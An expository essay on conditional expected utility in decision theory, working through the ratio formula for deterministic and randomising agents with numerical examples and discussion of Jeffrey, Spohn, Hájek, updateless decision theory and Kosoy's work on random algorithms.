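# Conditional expected utility of an action when the agent's actions are random: the ratio formula and its deterministic special case

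## What does it mean to score an action by a conditional expectation?

The conditional expected utility of an action is the probability-weighted average utility of the possible worlds in which an agent takes that action. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, uses this average as a score. The agent calculates it for each available action and picks the one with the highest score.

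The definition assumes that every world determines what the agent does. But some agents toss coins or run programs that draw random numbers, and for them a world may determine only that the agent takes one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The usual formula still yields a number in such cases, but in general that number is not a guide to how things would go if the agent acted differently.

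### Worlds, utility and the ratio rule

A world is one complete way things might be. A reasoner doesn't know which world is actual, so they assign probabilities to all of them. This assignment is the prior, ζ (zeta). Utility, u, is a number that measures how good a world is. It is a random variable, meaning a quantity that depends on which world is actual. Its expectation, E[u], is the sum over all worlds of each world's probability times its utility.

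Take an orchard whose harvest depends on a late frost in April and on the rain in July.

| World | Probability | Value of the harvest (u) |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, then a wet summer | 0.1 | 20 |
| Frost, then a dry summer | 0.3 | 40 |
| No frost, then a wet summer | 0.4 | 70 |
| No frost, then a dry summer | 0.2 | 100 |

The expected value of the harvest is 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 62.

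Now suppose April brings a frost. The last two worlds drop out. The two that remain have a total probability of 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 turns their probabilities back into a set that sums to 1:

E[u | frost] = (0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 40) / 0.4 = 14 / 0.4 = 35.

There is a compact way to write this. Let f be a variable that equals 1 in the worlds with a frost and 0 in the others. Multiplying by f wipes out the frost-free worlds, so

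E[u | frost] = E[u f] / E[f].

The ratio rule multiplies each world's utility by its probability, adds up these products over the worlds where the condition holds, and divides the sum by the probability of the condition. If that probability is zero, the rule gives 0/0, which is undefined. Conditional probability follows the same pattern, since the probability of S given A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) / P(A).

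A conditional probability is calculated the same way whichever event came first, and whether or not either one caused the other. In the table, the probability of an April frost is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 given a wet summer and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 given a dry one. Someone who didn't know whether there had been a frost would therefore be right to suspect one after a dry summer, but watering the orchard in July would not change whether it had happened.

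### From events to actions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. The mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whether or not they study. The student needs the probability of passing *if* they study, which requires a definition of "if".

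Conditional probability is the obvious candidate. Read "the probability of S if one does A" as P(S | A), and the score of an action becomes

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(A and S),

where the sum runs over the possible states S, in this case passing and failing.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, assigns utilities to the student's possible outcomes. After a dull week of study, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. After a week of fun, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. The student is 90% confident of passing given that they study and 20% confident given that they don't. Studying then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So the student should study, even though the week of fun has 4 more utility than studying if they pass and 6 more if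 they fail.

This is the ratio rule again, with "the student studies" in place of "there is a frost". To apply it, the student's prior has to cover the student's own choice. Suppose it gives studying a probability of 0.5. The two worlds with study then have probabilities 0.45 (pass) and 0.05 (fail). The numerator is 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.05, the denominator is 0.5, and the ratio is 0.1, as before. If the prior gave studying a probability of 0.2 instead, with the same 90% chance of passing given study, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor and the score would still be 0.1. The agent must give each of its actions a nonzero probability, but the size of that probability does not affect the score.

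Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, built a theory of preference on this score in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, and his later chapter *Decision* starts from the same idea. One attraction of the score is that it does not depend on how one divides the possibilities into states. The student could use pass and fail, or an easy paper and a hard one, and get the same score, provided that the utility of each combination of act and state is itself an average over the worlds it contains. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents this property as a form of Jeffrey's basic axiom. The property is easy to see from the ratio, because a different division only changes the order in which one adds up the same worlds.

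Philosophers also call the score news value. It measures how welcome it would be to learn that one is going to do A. A student who hears "you are going to study" should be pleased, because a pass is much more likely given that news.

### Good news and good results

An agent who is choosing usually wants to know how utility would differ if the agent acted, or were disposed to act, otherwise. This is a question about counterfactuals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) defines as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. Counterfactual dependence can differ from a conditional expectation because one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but does not cause it. Suppose the coin is equally likely to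 have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads, and utility is 1 if the second toss lands heads and 0 if it does not. Given heads on the first toss, expected utility is (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82. Given tails, it is 0.18. But if the first toss had gone the other way, the coin would have had the same bias and the second toss the same chance of heads, so the counterfactual difference is zero.

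Studying and passing go together because studying helps, so the two quantities rank the student's options the same way. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when the rankings differ.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the action whose performance would be the best news. Under EDT, an action's score is therefore Jeffrey's conditional expected utility, which is defined without reference to causes.

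Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the action that would bring about the best results. Its defenders still maximise expected utility, but they replace the conditional probability with a quantity that reflects the action's influence, such as the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A.

EDT is convenient because it doesn't rely on causation. Probabilistic dependence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers have argued over causation for centuries, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. The drawback is that EDT treats a mere sign of something good as a reason to act, much as someone might wish for heads on the first toss because the expectation after heads is 0.82.

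### Where the question about random actions came from

Random actions became a problem for this kind of score through a third view, updateless decision theory, which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, a program S that has received an input X and must return an output. If S returns Y instead of Z on input X, every program that calls S on that input will receive Y. So will every program that calls another routine that always gives the same output as S, even if the two have no physical contact. The agent should pick the output with the highest expected utility across all the programs it cares about, without first updating on X, which would mean eliminating the worlds that X rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A revision that the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to February 2010 moved the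 choice from single actions to policies, which assign an action to every possible observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this later form, in which the agent chooses the best policy as judged by its prior beliefs.

One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on the same forum a few months earlier. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent is asked to hand over the $100. On tails, a predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it would only lose $100 by paying, but an updateless agent still counts the tails world. If the predictor is always right, returning "pay" is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 on average, and refusing is worth $100.

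The calculation depends on how likely the predictor is to expect payment, given that the algorithm's output is "pay". So updateless decision theory also needs an expectation conditional on what the agent does, but the condition is now a statement about mathematics. A program's output on a fixed input is a settled fact, like a distant digit of π, and the agent is uncertain of it only because it has not finished the computation. Some of the worlds in its prior are impossible, since in them the program returns something other than its actual output. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition" subroutine would supply probabilities over such worlds, and did not try to say where they come from.

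Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, set out to replace that subroutine with something exact. Kosoy used optimal predictors, which are, roughly, algorithms with limited computing time that estimate a hard-to-compute quantity about as accurately as any other algorithm with similar resources. The predictors Kosoy needed generally use random advice, a random string of extra bits that the algorithm receives from outside. An agent that consults such a predictor before it acts is therefore random too, and may act differently on two runs with the same input. In a given world, the agent then takes action a only with some probability, so there is no definite set of worlds where it takes a to average over.

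Kosoy raised the difficulty in a forum post on logical counterfactuals for random algorithms, which LessWrong's *Counterfactuals* index lists under 6 January 2016. The post starts with a version in classical probability, which doesn't involve reasoning about unfinished computations. This version has a prior ζ over worlds, a utility u and a finite set of actions. Each world also has a list of action probabilities p, where p_a is the probability that the agent takes action a in that world and the entries sum to 1. The agent is deterministic if every p_a is 0 or 1 in every world, though it may still act differently in different worlds. It is random if some p_a lies strictly between 0 and 1 in some world. A random agent is much like the coin of unknown bias, because the world fixes the probabilities and the action is then drawn at random. Kosoy wanted a score for random agents that would reduce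 to the ordinary conditional expectation for deterministic ones, and chose a least-squares fit of utility to the action probabilities.

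## How is the score defined when each world fixes the agent's action?

When the agent is deterministic, exactly one action has probability 1 in each world, so the actions sort the worlds into groups that don't overlap and leave no world out. The score of an action a is the average utility in its group, with each world weighted by its probability:

E[u | p_a = 1] = E[u p_a] / E[p_a].

The proof is short. Write ζ(w) for the probability of world w, and W_a for the group of worlds where the agent takes a. Since p_a is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it,

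E[u p_a] = Σ ζ(w) u(w) p_a(w), summed over all worlds,
= Σ ζ(w) u(w), summed over the worlds in W_a.

For the same reason, E[p_a] is the sum of ζ(w) over the worlds in W_a, which is the probability of the group, ζ(W_a). Dividing one by the other gives

E[u p_a] / E[p_a] = Σ [ζ(w) / ζ(W_a)] u(w), summed over the worlds in W_a.

The fraction in square brackets is the probability of w given that the agent takes a, so the right-hand side is E[u | p_a = 1]. The proof relies on p_a being either 1, which keeps a world at full weight, or 0, which removes it. A world with p_a = 0.7 would stay in the sum at 70% of its weight, so the result would no longer be an average over a group of worlds where the agent takes a.

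### Four worlds and two actions

| World | Probability | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | A | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | B | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | B | 4 |

The scores are

A: (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 4 / 0.5 = 8,
B: (0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 2.6 / 0.5 = 5.2.

The agent takes each action with probability 0.5, so the weighted average of the scores is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 6.6, which equals the expected utility over all four worlds. The two are always equal. Multiplying each action's score by its probability gives E[u p_a], and summing over the actions gives E[u Σ p_a] = E[u], because the action probabilities sum to 1 in every world. So if one action scores above the overall expectation, another must score below it.

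La Mura and Shoham (1999), in *Expected Utility Networks*, state the same averaging rule for any way of dividing up an event. They also rescale utility so that the overall expectation is 1, which makes an event's score its share of expected utility divided by its probability. In the table, A's worlds contribute 4 of the 6.6 units of expected utility, or about 60.6%, and have 50% of the probability, so A's score is about 1.21. B's worlds contribute the other 39.4%, and B's score is about 0.79. By this measure, an event is good news if its score is above 1 and bad news if it is below 1.

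The probability of 0.5 for each action reflects the reasoner's uncertainty about which world is actual. The agent might be a program that the reasoner has only half read, or one that responds to a sensor the reasoner can't see. In world 1, the agent would take A every time it was run. If the agent instead tossed a fair coin in all four worlds, the overall probability of A would still be 0.5, but no world would determine its action, so the table could not have an action column.

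The table also doesn't show what the agent would have got from A in world 3, where it takes B and gets 6. The scores of 8 and 5.2 are averages over different worlds, so the gap of 2.8 between them may be due to the actions, to other differences between the worlds, or to both.

### What is an action?

In Jeffrey's theory, an action is a proposition, like "it will rain tomorrow". One can represent a proposition by the set of worlds where it is true, so action A in the table is the set containing worlds 1 and 2. Every set of worlds with a positive probability has a desirability, even if no one could bring it about. For example, the set containing worlds 1 and 3 has a desirability of (4 + 1.8) / 0.7, or about 8.3, although it isn't one of the agent's options.

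Jeffrey's main condition on desirability is the averaging rule. If two propositions cannot both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, showed that if desirability obeys this rule, including for infinite collections of propositions, there is a utility function on single worlds such that the desirability of any set of worlds with positive probability is the ratio of its total probability-weighted utility to its probability.

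Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, took a position between those of Jeffrey and the statistician Leonard Savage. For Savage, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the agent cannot influence which state is actual. The student who decided that studying was wasted effort mistakenly treated passing and failing as states that studying could not influence.

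*Reconciling Savage's and Luce's modeling of uncertainty* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2016) uses Luce's favourite example to illustrate his practical objection to Savage's approach. Someone can travel from New York to Boston by plane, bus, car or train, and each trip could turn out in ten ways. Each of Savage's states must specify how all four trips would go, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 states. Some of these include delays to both the plane and the car, although the traveller can take only one of the two and will never find out about the other.

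Luce and Krantz therefore defined an action on only some of the states. A "conditional decision" consists of an event and a consequence for each state in that event. For example, taking the plane has consequences only in the states where the traveller takes the plane. When utility depends only on consequences, the score is again the probability-weighted utility over the event, divided by the event's probability.

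This gives an action more structure than it has in Jeffrey's theory. Action A in the table becomes worlds 1 and 2 and their consequences, worth 10 and 0. A second conditional decision could cover the same worlds with consequences worth 7 in each, and it would score 7 instead of 8. In Jeffrey's theory a set of worlds has only one desirability, so to compare the two decisions you would have to describe the worlds in more detail and put each decision in its own set.

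Conditional decisions become problematic when they are combined. Luce and Krantz's version of the averaging rule applies to a union of two conditional decisions on separate events. In the table, the union of A and B covers all four worlds and is worth 6.6. Chance determines whether the agent ends up in A's worlds or B's within that union, but the agent determines this when choosing between A and B. Chai and colleagues agree with Spohn that it is hard to make sense of events that are both left to chance and chosen by the agent. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, also objects to these "disjunctive" decisions, allowing only that isolated examples may make some sense.

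Spohn's solution was to reinterpret the theory so that only a function defined on every state represents an act open to the agent. A function defined on only some of the states represents the same act, evaluated as if the agent had learned that the actual state is one of them. This reading is coherent, but it removes the reason for introducing conditional decisions, which was to let an agent's choice affect which events happen. Luce's later theory, published in 2000, gave each mode of travel its own separate set of possibilities.

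The deterministic score at the start of this section uses Jeffrey's treatment of actions, in which "the agent takes A" is an event like any other and has a prior probability.

### Actions with probability zero

Suppose the agent in the table becomes certain that it will take A. The four probabilities change to 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. A still scores 8, but B's score is 0/0, so the agent can't make the comparison it needs to choose between them. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that decision theory needs probabilities for the states of the world conditional on every action available to the agent, including the ones it will not take.

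Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that good self-knowledge makes this problem unavoidable. In their example, a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action, and a sufficiently accurate description of the environment, including the agent, gives every other action a probability of zero. So an agent that knew enough about itself could score only the action it was going to take.

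One response is to keep the agent uncertain, for instance by having it occasionally choose at random. Soares and Fallenstein find adding uncertainty unsatisfactory, and they give an example in which every action has a positive probability and the scores are still misleading. In it, an agent almost always takes a mediocre action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it learned that it was taking the best action, it would therefore also learn that it was damaged, and it would pay a considerable sum for someone to reset it.

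Some invented numbers show why a small probability doesn't help. Say that the mediocre action is worth 5, the best action is worth 8 to an agent in working order, and radiation damage costs 6. Let ε be the probability of a hit. The best action then scores

ε × (8 − 6) / ε = 2,

and the mediocre action scores 5. The ε cancels, so the best action scores 2 whether a hit has a probability of one in ten or one in a billion. The agent will stick with the mediocre action, even though an undamaged agent would gain 3 by switching.

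Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined scores are not the main problem. When an action is very unlikely, its score depends on whatever would lead the agent to take it, which may have nothing to do with what the action would achieve. I think their example supports this conclusion without any random choice by the agent, since each world still fixes what the agent does.

### Conditional probability without the ratio

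Another response is to give up the idea that a conditional probability has to be a ratio. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that the ratio is an analysis of a concept people already had, and that the analysis is wrong in some cases. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth, with equal areas equally likely. The probability that the point is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, seems to be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero and the ratio is undefined. Hájek also thinks it self-evident that any proposition that could be true has a probability of 1 given itself, even if its unconditional probability is zero.

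Hájek's proposal is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion and to derive unconditional probability from it. Karl Popper and others had already supplied axioms for this. The most important one for present purposes is a multiplication rule:

P(S and B, given C) = P(S, given B and C) × P(B, given C).

If C must be true, it can be omitted, and the rule becomes P(S and B) = P(S, given B) × P(B). Dividing by P(B) when it is positive gives the ratio P(S, given B) = P(S and B) / P(B). The probability of S given B can still exist when P(B) is zero.

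The agent that was certain of taking A could then still have a score for B. It might hold, as a basic fact about its beliefs, that worlds 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 given B. B would then score 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, as before. But the multiplication rule doesn't favor these particular numbers. When P(B) = 0, the rule reduces to 0 = x × 0, which is true for any x, so probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would satisfy it equally well. If B is compatible only with worlds 3 and 4, its score could be anything from 4 to 6. Hájek's approach allows B to have a score, but the agent needs some other reason to settle on a particular one.

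Giving B a small probability and letting it shrink to zero doesn't supply that reason by itself, because the limit depends on how the probability shrinks. For example, a band of even width around the equator has half its area in the west, however narrow it gets. But if the band is always twice as wide in the west as in the east, the western share tends to 2/3 as it narrows. Hájek mentions such uneven bands, and says that anyone who relies on limits needs a way to exclude them without assuming the answer. Similarly, if B becomes rare while the probabilities of worlds 3 and 4 stay in the proportion 3 to 2, its score tends to 5.2. If world 4's probability shrinks much faster than world 3's, the score tends to 6.

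Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of conditioning on propositions with probability zero and concludes that such conditional probabilities are mostly more trouble than they are worth. For the equator, a symmetry at least favours 1/2, but an agent usually has no such symmetry from which to work out what its world would be like if it did something it is certain not to do.

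### Can an agent assign probabilities to its own options?

Some philosophers think the mistake comes earlier, when the prior assigns any probability to the agent's own actions. Spohn held that an adequate model of a decision must not contain the agent's probabilities for their own actions, explicitly or implicitly.

One of Spohn's arguments is that these probabilities play no role in the decision. A decision maker chooses by how much they like each act, which depends on what they expect to result from it and how much they would like those results. Nobody could infer an act's probability from the person's choices or preferences. The deterministic score partly supports this argument, since an action's probability cancels as long as it isn't zero.

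Spohn also argues that bets can't measure how likely you think you are to do something. Degrees of belief are commonly measured by the odds a person will accept on a small bet. But suppose someone lets you stake $1 to win $1,000 if you wear shorts outdoors this afternoon. If the money is worth the cold, you will take the bet and put on the shorts. From your decision, the other person can learn how much you mind the cold, but not how likely you had thought you were to wear shorts.

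People do say things like "it's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn reads this as a prediction about the speaker's circumstances, namely that they probably won't face a choice in which wearing shorts is the best option. Once they face the choice, the remark is no longer appropriate.

The principle has a surprisingly wide reach, because a probability for an act can hide in a probability for something else. If the probability of S differs depending on whether the agent does H, then

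P(H) = [P(S) − P(S | not H)] / [P(S | H) − P(S | not H)].

The student in the earlier example has a 90% chance of passing if they study and a 20% chance if they don't. If they also put their overall chance of passing at 55%, then the probability that they study must be (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5. So to forbid the student a probability of studying, Spohn must also forbid them an overall probability of passing. On these grounds Spohn rejected Jeffrey's theory as it stood and Luce and Krantz's theory as originally interpreted.

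Spohn preferred a model by Peter Fishburn, which has a separate probability distribution over consequences for each act. In the four-world example, A would give utilities of 10 and 0 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and B would give utilities of 6 and 4 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The scores are still 8 and 5.2, and the acts themselves need no probabilities. This avoids the zero-probability problem, but the model no longer has a single prior from which the scores follow, or an overall expectation of 6.6.

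The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Hájek lists several others who hold some version of it, including Dorothy Edgington, who thinks it would be absurd if people had to work out how likely they were to do something before they could judge what would follow from it. In his 2003 article, Hájek uses this position as further support for primitive conditional probability, because if agents have no probabilities for their own acts, the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's formula can't be ratios.

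Hájek later rejected the position itself, arguing that an agent can rationally assign probabilities to its options while deliberating about them. James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, had already replied to Levi that the argument depends on a faulty model of how to measure belief. Joyce added that agents can't reach a deliberate decision without beliefs about what they will do, even though these beliefs don't help justify the act.

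The reply about measurement seems right to me. A bet on one's own act changes the reasons for doing it, so it is a poor way to find out what the person believed beforehand. The person may still have had a degree of belief, just as a drop of water has a temperature even if a warm thermometer would change it. Edgington's point concerns which judgement has to come first, so it is also compatible with having probabilities for one's own acts. And Spohn's ban on overall probabilities causes practical problems. A student who is still deciding whether to study may also need to decide whether to put down a deposit on a flat near the university, and for that they need some idea of how likely they are to pass.

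Spohn's first argument is harder to answer, because the probability of an act makes no difference to the deterministic score unless it is zero. But this shows that the probability plays no part in the choice, and an agent can still hold a belief that plays no part in its choice. The dispute also matters less when the prior belongs to someone other than the agent. Henry Kyburg held that people cannot assign probabilities to their own free choices, but he allowed that onlookers may be able to. A programmer who is unsure what a program will do can give each of its possible actions a positive probability and calculate every score, even if the program, with full knowledge of its own code, could not.

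## What is the ratio formula for random actions, and why is it tempting?

If the program calls a random number generator before it acts, even complete knowledge of its code and inputs gives only a probability p_a for each action a. The proof of the deterministic score, which requires every p_a to be 0 or 1, doesn't cover this case. But anyone who knows the probabilities can still calculate E[u p_a] / E[p_a], and the result is a conditional expectation once the model includes the generator's output.

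### Where random actions come from

Some agents randomise on purpose. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, says that people commonly flip a coin to decide what to do, but finds the practice hard to make sense of. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, explains the difficulty with a driver at a stop sign. The driver would like to go straight through the empty intersection, but a patrol officer may be watching. If the driver assigns a probability to the officer's presence, stopping and driving on each have an expected utility. The expected utility of tossing a coin to choose between them lies between those two values, so it can never exceed that of the better option.

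Agents can still have reasons to randomise. A football player taking a penalty doesn't want the goalkeeper to guess the direction of the shot. If both go left or right with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, and this is the only pair of strategies for which that is true. A diner who picks dishes with probabilities that match how good they expect each one to be will mostly eat well and sometimes discover something better. Icard also argues that a random device provably helps an agent with limited memory, even if the agent is otherwise ideal.

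Other agents are random because of error or limited effort. Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, reviews economic models in which people with limited resources for finding the best option choose at random, with better options more probable. Engineers also often add noise to a program to improve it. For example, AlphaZero, a champion program for the board game Go, randomises which moves it explores. Kosoy's predictors, which use strings of random advice, also belong in this group.

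The ratio formula requires only the action probabilities, so it applies whether or not randomising was a good idea. Icard's agent chooses one set of probabilities, which holds in every state of the world. In Kosoy's setting, a world includes the agent itself, so the probabilities can differ between worlds.

### The two-stage experiment

Suppose a computer is equally likely to be running either of two versions of a program. One version takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2. The other reverses these probabilities. We can call the two possible worlds the 80% world and the 20% world, after the probability of action 1.

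A run of the program first draws a world w from the prior ζ, then draws an action a from that world's list of action probabilities, p. The probability of drawing world w and then action a is ζ(w) p_a(w).

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% world | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20% world | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Mathematicians call the rule for the second draw a Markov kernel. nLab's *Markov kernel*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, describes such a kernel as assigning each input a probability distribution over possible outputs. Here the inputs are worlds, the outputs are actions and the kernel is p. A deterministic agent is a special case, because an ordinary function is a kernel that gives one output probability 1 for each input. Random's *Kernels and Operators*, part of an online course in probability,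 suggests treating a kernel as a generalised matrix. In the example, p is a matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each of which sums to 1.

The joint distribution in the table is the semidirect product of ζ and p, which Kosoy writes as ζ⋉p. For finitely many worlds, Friedrich defines it by the same multiplication as in the table. If the rows of the matrix are all the same, the world and the action are independent, and the semidirect product is the ordinary product of two distributions. The 2020 paper *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* uses ⊗ for both kinds of product.

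*Latent Process Generator Matching* (2026) states a theorem that a prior and a kernel together determine exactly one joint distribution. By the same theorem, one can calculate an expectation over the joint distribution by averaging over the outputs for each input and then averaging over the inputs.

### Deriving the formula

The probability of action a is the total of its column in the joint table:

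P(a) = Σ ζ(w) p_a(w) = E[p_a].

Dividing each entry in the column by this total gives the probability of each world, given that the draw produced a:

P(w | a) = ζ(w) p_a(w) / E[p_a].

The expected utility given a is the average of u with these probabilities as weights:

E[u | a] = Σ u(w) ζ(w) p_a(w) / E[p_a] = E[u p_a] / E[p_a].

This is the ratio formula. The expectation on the left is over ζ⋉p, a distribution on pairs of a world and an action. The two on the right are over worlds alone, so calculating them doesn't require listing the pairs.

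Conditioning on a deterministic agent's action keeps some worlds and removes the rest, but with a random agent it can keep part of a world's weight. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, illustrates this with a pump that pushes one litre of water a second through three pipes, which carry 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the flow. Ordinary conditioning is like blocking the middle pipe while the pump keeps up its output, so that the other two carry 3/4 and 1/4. Now suppose instead that all three pipes have taps, which are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2 open. Multiplying each pipe's share by the fraction its tap is open gives 12/36, 4/36 and 3/36. These add up to 19/36, so the new flows are 12/19, 4/19 and 3/19. In the ratio formula, a world's prior probability corresponds to the width of a pipe, and p_a to how far its tap is open.

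Medicine routinely uses the same arithmetic. In another of Jacobs's examples, 5% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. The probability of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.425, so the probability of disease given a positive result is 0.045 / 0.425, or about 10.6%. The patient's condition corresponds to the state of the world, and the test result corresponds to the random action.

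Kosoy's general definition of conditioning on the output of a random process, in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), follows the same steps. One forms the joint distribution, conditions on the output, and keeps only the resulting probabilities of the inputs.

### Utility of worlds and utility of outcomes

Suppose the program's owner receives 10 when the program takes action 1 and 5 when it takes action 2. The owner then receives an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 in the 80% world and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 in the 20% world.

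The averages of 9 and 6 are world-level utilities, which depend only on the world because they already average over the program's coin tosses. The payments of 10 and 5 are outcome-level utilities. In general, an outcome-level utility depends on both the world and the action that the tosses produce, though in this example only the action matters. Decision theory normally uses outcome-level utilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of expected utility, for instance, an act and a state together specify an outcome.

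Kosoy's formula uses world-level utility, since u has a single value in each world, just as p_a does. The ratio values in the example are

action 1: (0.5 × 9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 6 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 4.2 / 0.5 = 8.4,
action 2: (0.5 × 9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 6 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 3.3 / 0.5 = 6.6.

One can get the same numbers from the probabilities of the worlds. Given action 1, the 80% world has probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and the 20% world has probability 0.2, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. (The 80% world has probability 0.8 given action 1 only because the two worlds are equally likely and their probabilities of action 1 add up to 1. With a different prior it would have some other probability.)

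There is also an outcome-level version of the formula. Write U_a(w) for the utility of taking action a in world w, and U for the utility of whichever action the draw produces. Averaging U_a instead of u in the last step of the derivation gives

E[U | a] = E[U_a p_a] / E[p_a].

For action 1 this is (0.5 × 10 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 10, and for action 2 it is 5.

The two kinds of utility are related by

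u(w) = Σ p_b(w) U_b(w), summed over all the actions b.

Icard's expression for the expected utility of a randomised choice contains a sum of this form, inside an average over the states of the world. Before conditioning, the outcome-level and world-level expectations are equal, as the law of total expectation guarantees. The first is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the second is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5. After conditioning on an action, they can differ. The 80% world's utility of 9 includes 20% of the payment for action 2, which stays in the calculation even when action 1 is drawn. The ratio values are therefore only 1.8 apart, although the payments are 5 apart.

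Averaging over the tosses first makes no difference when the tosses don't affect utility. For example, an auditor might read the program's code without running it, and pay 9 for the version with an 80% chance of action 1 and 6 for the version with a 20% chance. The payment is the same whichever action the program then takes, so U_a equals u for both actions, and both versions of the formula give 8.4 and 6.6. The predictor in counterfactual mugging is a little like this auditor, because it pays the agent for what the agent would do, not for anything the agent has done. World-level utility can represent both the auditor's payments and the owner's, but both arrangements give 9 and 6, so you can't tell from u and p alone which one is in force.

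### The attractions of the ratio

Kosoy went on to reject the ratio but called it tempting. It has most of the properties we want from a conditional expected utility, and each takes a line or two to prove.

The ratio formula is the same as the formula for the deterministic score, so the two agree wherever the deterministic score applies. Someone who already accepts that score for deterministic agents can adopt the ratio formula without changing any of the scores they already have.

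The ratio formula's values, weighted by the actions' probabilities, also average to the overall expected utility. The earlier proof for deterministic agents still works because it relied only on the action probabilities summing to 1 in each world. In the example, 0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 6.6 = 7.5. An action with zero probability has no ratio value, but it would have no weight in the average anyway.

No action can score above the best world or below the worst. Suppose u is at least m and at most M in every world. Since p_a is never negative,

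m p_a ≤ u p_a ≤ M p_a.

Taking expectations and dividing by E[p_a] shows that the ratio value lies between m and M. This rules out absurd scores, such as 50 for an action when no world is worth more than 9. It also means that neither action in the example can score 10 or 5, the payments the owner receives.

The ratio exists whenever E[p_a] is positive, so an action needs only some chance of being taken in a world that the prior doesn't rule out. This helps with the self-knowledge problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised, in which a deterministic agent that knows enough about itself can score only the action it will take. A random agent that knew it was in the 80% world would still take each action with positive probability, so it could score both. Both would score 9, though, because only one world would be left to average over.

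Like the deterministic score, this score depends only on the proportions of an action's probabilities across worlds, not on their overall size. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, a 2018 paper on updating with uncertain evidence, includes a general form of this result. Suppose the program had a third action that it nearly always took, and its probabilities of action 1 fell to 0.08 and 0.02. If the worlds were still worth 9 and 6, action 1 would still score 8.4.

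Finally, the outcome-level version matches what someone would find by keeping records. Suppose they repeat the two-stage experiment many times, drawing a new world each time, and write down the action and the utility they receive. By Borel's law of large numbers, which Kosoy uses as a guide to how probabilities should behave, an event with probability q happens in a share q of the trials in the long run. Each pair of a world and an action therefore makes up a share ζ(w) p_a(w) of the record. Among the entries for action a, the average utility approaches

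Σ ζ(w) p_a(w) U_a(w) / Σ ζ(w) p_a(w) = E[U_a p_a] / E[p_a].

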